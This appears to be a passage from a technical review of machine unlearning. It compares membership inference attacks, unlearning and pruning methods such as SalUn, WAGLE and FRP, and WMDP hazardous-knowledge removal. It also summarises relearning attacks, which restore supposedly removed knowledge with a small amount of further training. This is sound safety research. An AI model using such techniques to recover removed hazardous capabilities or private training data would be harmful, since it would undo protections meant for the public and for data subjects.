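Accuracy and simple membership attacks can both miss remaining traces of the forget set. Xiao and colleagues found that such an attack's score also varies with how the experimenter trains it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. A population attack, like the one in the 2023 paper, applies the same decision rule to every example, while a per-example attack builds a separate rule for each.

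U-LiRA, short for unlearning likelihood ratio attack, is a per-example attack that works as follows:

1. Train many models on different samples of the data, so that a given image is in the training set of some and not of others.
2. Run the unlearning method on the models that trained on the image, with the image in the forget set.
3. Record how confident each model is in the image's correct label, and fit one normal distribution to the unlearned models and another to the models that never saw the image.
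4. Measure the target model's confidence on the image and calculate which distribution makes that value more likely.

Suppose models never trained on an unusual photograph of a ship give the correct label a confidence of about 0.3, while unlearned models still give it about 0.7. A target model with a confidence of 0.68 has almost certainly trained on the photograph. A population attack that infers training only from confidences above 0.9 would wrongly classify the image as forgotten.

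Hayes and colleagues found that population attacks overestimate the privacy that unlearning provides for both image classifiers and language models. Unlearning made some forgotten examples less exposed to attack and others more exposed. It can also harm people who never asked for deletion. With two leading algorithms, one of which they credit to Jia and colleagues, more than half of the retained examples leaked more information after unlearning than before.

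Li and colleagues ran the U-LiRA attack on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,280 unlearned models. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random forgotten image as more likely to have been forgotten than a random unseen one, and guessing gives 0.5. GSUO had the lowest AUC of the unlearning methods, at 0.749. The AUC for ℓ1-sparse unlearning was therefore higher, meaning the attack ranked about three-quarters of such pairs or more correctly. Each forget set came from a single class, so this result may not hold for forget sets spread across classes.

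An attacker who can query the model both before and after unlearning has a further advantage. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) trained an attack that uses both sets of outputs to classify images as forgotten, retained or unseen. They tested it on a method from the 2023 paper that they call "Sparsity" and describe as weight pruning, so it may not be the ℓ1 method. They also tested it on Retrain, which is exact unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the attack's F1 score for forgotten images, which combines precision and recall, was 76.67% against Sparsity and 79.70% against Retrain. On Tiny ImageNet, the scores were 90.24% and 91.24%. Because the attack works just as well against exact unlearning, the leak comes mainly from access to both versions of the model, and a better unlearning method would not stop it.

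### The NeurIPS competition and the role of sparsity

The 2023 NeurIPS competition also scored methods example by example. Contestants received a model that predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces, and had to remove some of those people's images in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. To estimate ε in the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues compared the outputs of many unlearned and many retrained models on each forgotten image. They looked for the one or two thresholds that best separated the two groups and calculated

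ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates of the best rule. If δ is negligible and both rates are 30%, ε is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If both are 10%, the models are easier to tell apart and ε is about 2.2. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halves the points for that image. The average over all images is the forgetting score, which the organisers then reduced if the model was less accurate than Retrain.

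Methods with similar accuracy on the forget set could differ widely on this score. The main evidence for ℓ1-sparse unlearning in random forgetting is that its UA is close to Retrain's, and under this definition that is weak evidence. The organisers did not test ℓ1-sparse unlearning, but one leading entry, Sebastian, pruned 99% of the weights. It had the best forgetting score of the methods they analysed but lost the most points for reduced accuracy. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, it was by far the best method when the organisers reused its original settings.

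Sebastian's success does not show that sparsity itself helps. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, most entries first erase by damaging part of the network, then repair the damage by training on the retain set. Sebastian's pruning is its erasing step. Cadet and colleagues tested what appears to be the same entry, under the name PRMQ, and describe it as reinitializing parts of the network after pruning. They recommend three methods as baselines, FT and the competition entries Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose. Both entries resisted U-LiRA, and both erase by resetting some weights.

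Resetting weights can reduce test accuracy. Dine and colleagues tried both entries on a VGG-16 that had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. After ten epochs, Convolution Transpose was almost equally accurate on forgotten and test images (77.14% and 76.87%), but a retrained model reached 92.53% on the test images. Masked Small Gradients kept a test accuracy of 86.65% but was 3.3 points more accurate on the forgotten images than on the test images. As further training restored the models' accuracy, the membership attack became more successful.

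ℓ1-sparse unlearning with a decaying γ follows a similar pattern: a strong penalty disturbs the weights early on, and later epochs restore accuracy. The disturbance may matter more than the fact that it pushes weights towards zero. Jia and colleagues compare the method with FT, GA, influence unlearning and Retrain, none of which separates these two effects. A more direct test would replace the ℓ1 penalty with ℓ2 decay or random noise that moves the weights equally far, keep the same schedule, and tune each version equally well.

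## Language models and hazardous knowledge

The 2023 paper could compare every unlearned image classifier with Retrain. Retraining a large language model for that comparison takes too much computation, and *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers cannot identify exactly which training texts gave the model the knowledge they want to remove. The goal is also to remove a capability rather than a set of records. The forget set becomes a sample of text on the unwanted subject, and the retain set is general text largely unrelated to it.

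A standard test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons or attacks but harmless in itself. The benchmark also supplies papers and documents to use as the forget set. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an ideal unlearned model scores about 25% on WMDP, the same as guessing, and does as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

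Chance accuracy therefore replaces Retrain as the target, but it is a rough substitute. A model that never saw the hazardous texts might still beat chance by using general biology knowledge or ruling out implausible options. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues therefore made a version of the biology questions that is harder to answer through such shortcuts.

### From pruning masks to update masks

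The Michigan State group's later methods still concentrate unlearning on some of the weights but no longer set the others to zero. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this change: a good sparse pattern is hard to find for a large model, and a sparse model may perform worse. They replace the pruning mask with an update mask, which marks the weights that unlearning may change and leaves the others at their old values.

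SalUn computes the gradient of the forget loss for each weight and selects the half with the largest absolute gradients. It then gives the forget images random wrong labels and trains the selected weights on these images and the retain set. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 10% or 50% of the training data must be forgotten. The average gap covers the same four measures as the disparity average.

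| Method | UA, 10% forgotten | Average gap | UA, 50% forgotten | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 5.24% | 0 | 7.91% | 0 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 4.19% | 2.26 | 1.44% | 5.72 |
| Random labels, all weights | 7.61% | 7.15 | 4.80% | 6.65 |
| SalUn | 2.85% | 1.15 | 7.75% | 2.65 |

When 10% of the training data is to be forgotten, ℓ1-sparse unlearning comes closer to Retrain on unlearning accuracy (UA), but SalUn leads on average because it keeps more accuracy and does better on the membership attack. At 50%, the ℓ1-sparse model misclassifies 6.87% of the test images but only 1.44% of the images it was meant to forget, so it has forgotten little. Its UA also varies widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 6.33 points.

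Unlike ℓ1-sparse unlearning, SalUn trains on the forget set, so these results do not isolate the effect of using a mask instead of a penalty. Random labelling with updates to all the weights is a closer control, and the mask made a large difference in that comparison. Fan and colleagues also tried ℓ1-sparse unlearning on an image-generating diffusion model, which still produced images of aeroplanes after the unlearning meant to remove them.

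### How WAGLE scores weights

WAGLE extends the update mask to language models. It starts from the claim that the benefit of pruning "does not directly apply to LLM unlearning", because pruning scores ignore the forget set. For example, Wanda, a pruning method for language models, scores each weight by its size and how active its input is, but only to preserve general performance.

Jia and colleagues first restricted unlearning to the weights that the pruning method Wanda would keep. The fewer weights they allowed to change, the less the model forgot. This is weak evidence against sparsity, since a model can be expected to change less when fewer of its weights are allowed to change.

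WAGLE's own score comes from a thought experiment. Suppose a developer multiplies weight i by 1 + μ, where μ is small, and the model then readjusts to minimise its retain loss. The score estimates the resulting change in the forget loss:

1. The multiplication changes the weight by μθ_i.
2. The readjustment changes it by about −μ·g_r,i/c, where g_r,i is the gradient of the retain loss. The constant c stands in for the Hessian of the retain loss.
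3. Multiplying the total change by g_f,i, the gradient of the forget loss, gives the change in that loss.

Dropping the common factor μ leaves

S_i ∝ θ_i·g_f,i − (1/c)·g_r,i·g_f,i

The first term estimates how much the forget loss depends on the weight, and the second corrects for the retain set. WAGLE selects the weights whose scores are largest in magnitude.

Take two weights and let c = 1:

| Weight | θ | g_f | g_r | Score |
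|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 − 0.0002 = 0.0048 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.015 − 0.003 = 0.012 |

Magnitude selects A, which is ten times as large. WAGLE selects B, because the forget loss is 30 times as sensitive to it.

The derivation has a gap. If the model can readjust weight i itself, it will undo the multiplication, and the forget loss will not change. The first term survives only because the derivation leaves out a second-derivative term. With the second-derivative term restored, and the same approximation for the Hessian, θ_i·g_f,i cancels and only the second term remains.

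The first term probably matters little on WMDP, because the experiments set c to 0.000001. If the retain gradient of a model with 7 billion weights has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.000012. For a weight of 0.02, the second term is then about 600 times as large as the first. The ranking therefore favours weights to which both losses are sensitive, and does not specifically identify weights that matter only for hazardous knowledge. The score is best treated as a heuristic and judged by its results.

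### WAGLE on WMDP

Jia and colleagues tested WAGLE on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, with two unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget texts as answers to avoid and is more stable than plain gradient ascent (GA). The table shows the average error on the biology and cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives an error of 75%.

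| Method | Weights that may change | Error on hazardous questions | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference | All | 65.6% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference | Chosen by magnitude | 50.3% | 54.8% |
| Gradient difference | Chosen by Wanda | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| Gradient difference | Chosen by WAGLE | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| NPO | All | 68.7% | 37.5% |
| NPO | Chosen by magnitude | 60.2% | 49.5% |
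| NPO | Chosen by Wanda | 51.2% | 55.2% |
| NPO | Chosen by WAGLE | 70.3% | 50.3% |

Compared with changing all the weights, WAGLE improves forgetting by only two or three points but keeps the MMLU score 11 to 13 points higher. The masks work best when they freeze only 5% to 20% of the weights.

The WMDP comparison does not include a random mask, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from freezing weights regardless of which ones are chosen. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a random mask did slightly worse than changing every weight, on both forgetting and general performance. This suggests that the choice of weights matters.

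None of these experiments tests a pruned model. In the rows for magnitude and Wanda, the unselected weights keep their old values and can still carry hazardous knowledge, whereas in the 2023 experiments those weights were zero. The results show that pruning scores make poor update masks for language models, but they don't show whether unlearning would be easier in a language model that is already sparse.

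### Setting weights to zero in a language model

Other researchers do set weights to zero in language models, but as the unlearning step itself. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) remove whole neurons by selective pruning. They score each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on the forget data by its average absolute activation on the retain data. They remove the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, then recalculate the scores and repeat. Recalculating helps because other parts of a network can take over the function of removed parts.

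The method was tested on the ability to predict computer code. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, it cut accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. Cutting accuracy on code by 80% reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Hazardous biology may be similarly hard to separate from ordinary biology, because the two have much in common.

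*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing weight sparsity on WMDP. Its method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), scores individual weights instead of neurons. It sets 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero, favouring large weights whose inputs are more active on forget text than on retain text. The paper compares FRP with selective pruning and with RMU, a common method that pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction.

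They also tested for relearning, the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training. In the WMDP test, this training used only harmless text. The next table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, where the target is 25%.

| Model and method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after further training | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 44.6% | 43.0% | 58.6% |
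| RMU | 27.0% | 42.4% | 57.4% |
| Selective pruning | 41.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| FRP | 34.4% | 37.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU came close to the target on Zephyr but then lost almost all of its effect. The two pruning methods were much more stable, but selective pruning had removed little hazardous knowledge. FRP removed more but still left both models well above chance, and it lowered MMLU scores by 5 points for Zephyr and 12 for Qwen.

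Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the stability. The gradient of a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on text that leaves the input inactive cannot change the weight. If FRP removes weights whose inputs respond mainly to hazardous text, training on harmless text will not restore them. The protection weakens when the new training data include hazardous text, which reactivates those inputs. The pruning mask itself offers no protection, because anyone who has the weights can also train those set to zero.

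Neither of the 2023 methods appears in this comparison or in WAGLE's. FRP removes far fewer weights than the 95% pruned in the 2023 experiments, and it uses the forget set to choose which weights to remove, which the 2023 pruning approach was meant to avoid.

Methods based on sparse autoencoders, such as CRISP and the one in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), use a sparse representation of a model's activations and don't require its weights to be sparse. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The unlearning method then targets the features linked to the unwanted subject.

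### Removed or hidden?

RMU's reversal on Zephyr suggests that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in models with 3 billion weights that had been trained to forget facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that raise the answer's probability should lose influence. With most methods, the larger change was that other neurons began to lower that probability.

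This estimate of influence is only approximate, but the relearning results support the same conclusion. After unlearning, the models answered none of the questions in the forget set correctly. Yang and colleagues then retrained a Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. It answered 68% correctly after unlearning with GA and 53% after unlearning with RMU. The new training data did not contain these answers, so the model must still have held much of the information. A penalty on the growth of suppressing neurons reduced the figure to 15%.

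A model that relearns forgotten text may be recovering hidden knowledge or learning the text again from the new data. The fair comparison is therefore with a clean model, one that never saw the forget set. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on TOFU, which uses invented authors, so a clean model takes little compute to train. They measured how easily the forgotten text could be extracted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before relearning, FRP almost matched the clean model (0.062 against 0.060). After prolonged training on data that included the forget set, the score was 0.365 for the clean model, 0.752 for FRP, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. Setting the weights to zero had therefore slowed relearning compared with the other methods, but had not made the model equivalent to a clean one.

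The Michigan State group has tried to slow relearning by changing the objective instead of selecting weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, define a forget loss that is low when the model has forgotten. They then minimise the highest value that this loss can reach if someone moves the weights by a distance of up to ρ. To a first approximation, this means minimising

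ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

where ℓ_f is the forget loss and ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖ is the length of its gradient. The second term is the most that a small move can add. Keeping it low makes the loss flat around the unlearned model, so that a little further training has less effect. This technique, known as sharpness-aware minimisation, consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. The protection covers only moves of about size ρ, however, and longer training can take the weights further.

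The 2023 error bound also depends on curvature, but of the training loss rather than the forget loss. The forget loss can be flat without any weight being zero, so these results are not evidence for or against sparsity.

### Models that never saw the data

For hazardous knowledge, the nearest equivalent of Retrain is a model trained from the start on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They listed terms from WMDP's biology documents and removed training documents that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones.

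The filtered models did poorly on the hazardous questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

A filter can miss relevant documents and discard harmless ones, whereas exact unlearning starts from a known list of records. The filter used less than 1% of the training computation, but developers have to apply it before training, so it cannot remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model.

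A more recent study found filtering much easier to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights on the rest. They then measured how much further training on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each filtered model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text.

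| Method, largest model | Further training needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with GA during training | 2.09 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which takes one GA step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. GA has a poor record when developers apply it to a finished model, but here it raised the amount of further training needed about twentyfold, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

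These figures are compatible with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. That paper tested models almost seven times as large and measured their accuracy on questions about a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which it may learn to do before it can answer medical questions. On such questions, their model still did worse than the filtered one after much longer training.

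Sparsity could also be used at this earlier stage. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes methods that confine dual-use knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can prune those weights before release. One training run then yields a complete model for trusted users and a pruned one for everyone else. This reverses the order of "prune first, then unlearn", since the training prepares the model for pruning. The developer must also decide before training which knowledge should be removable.
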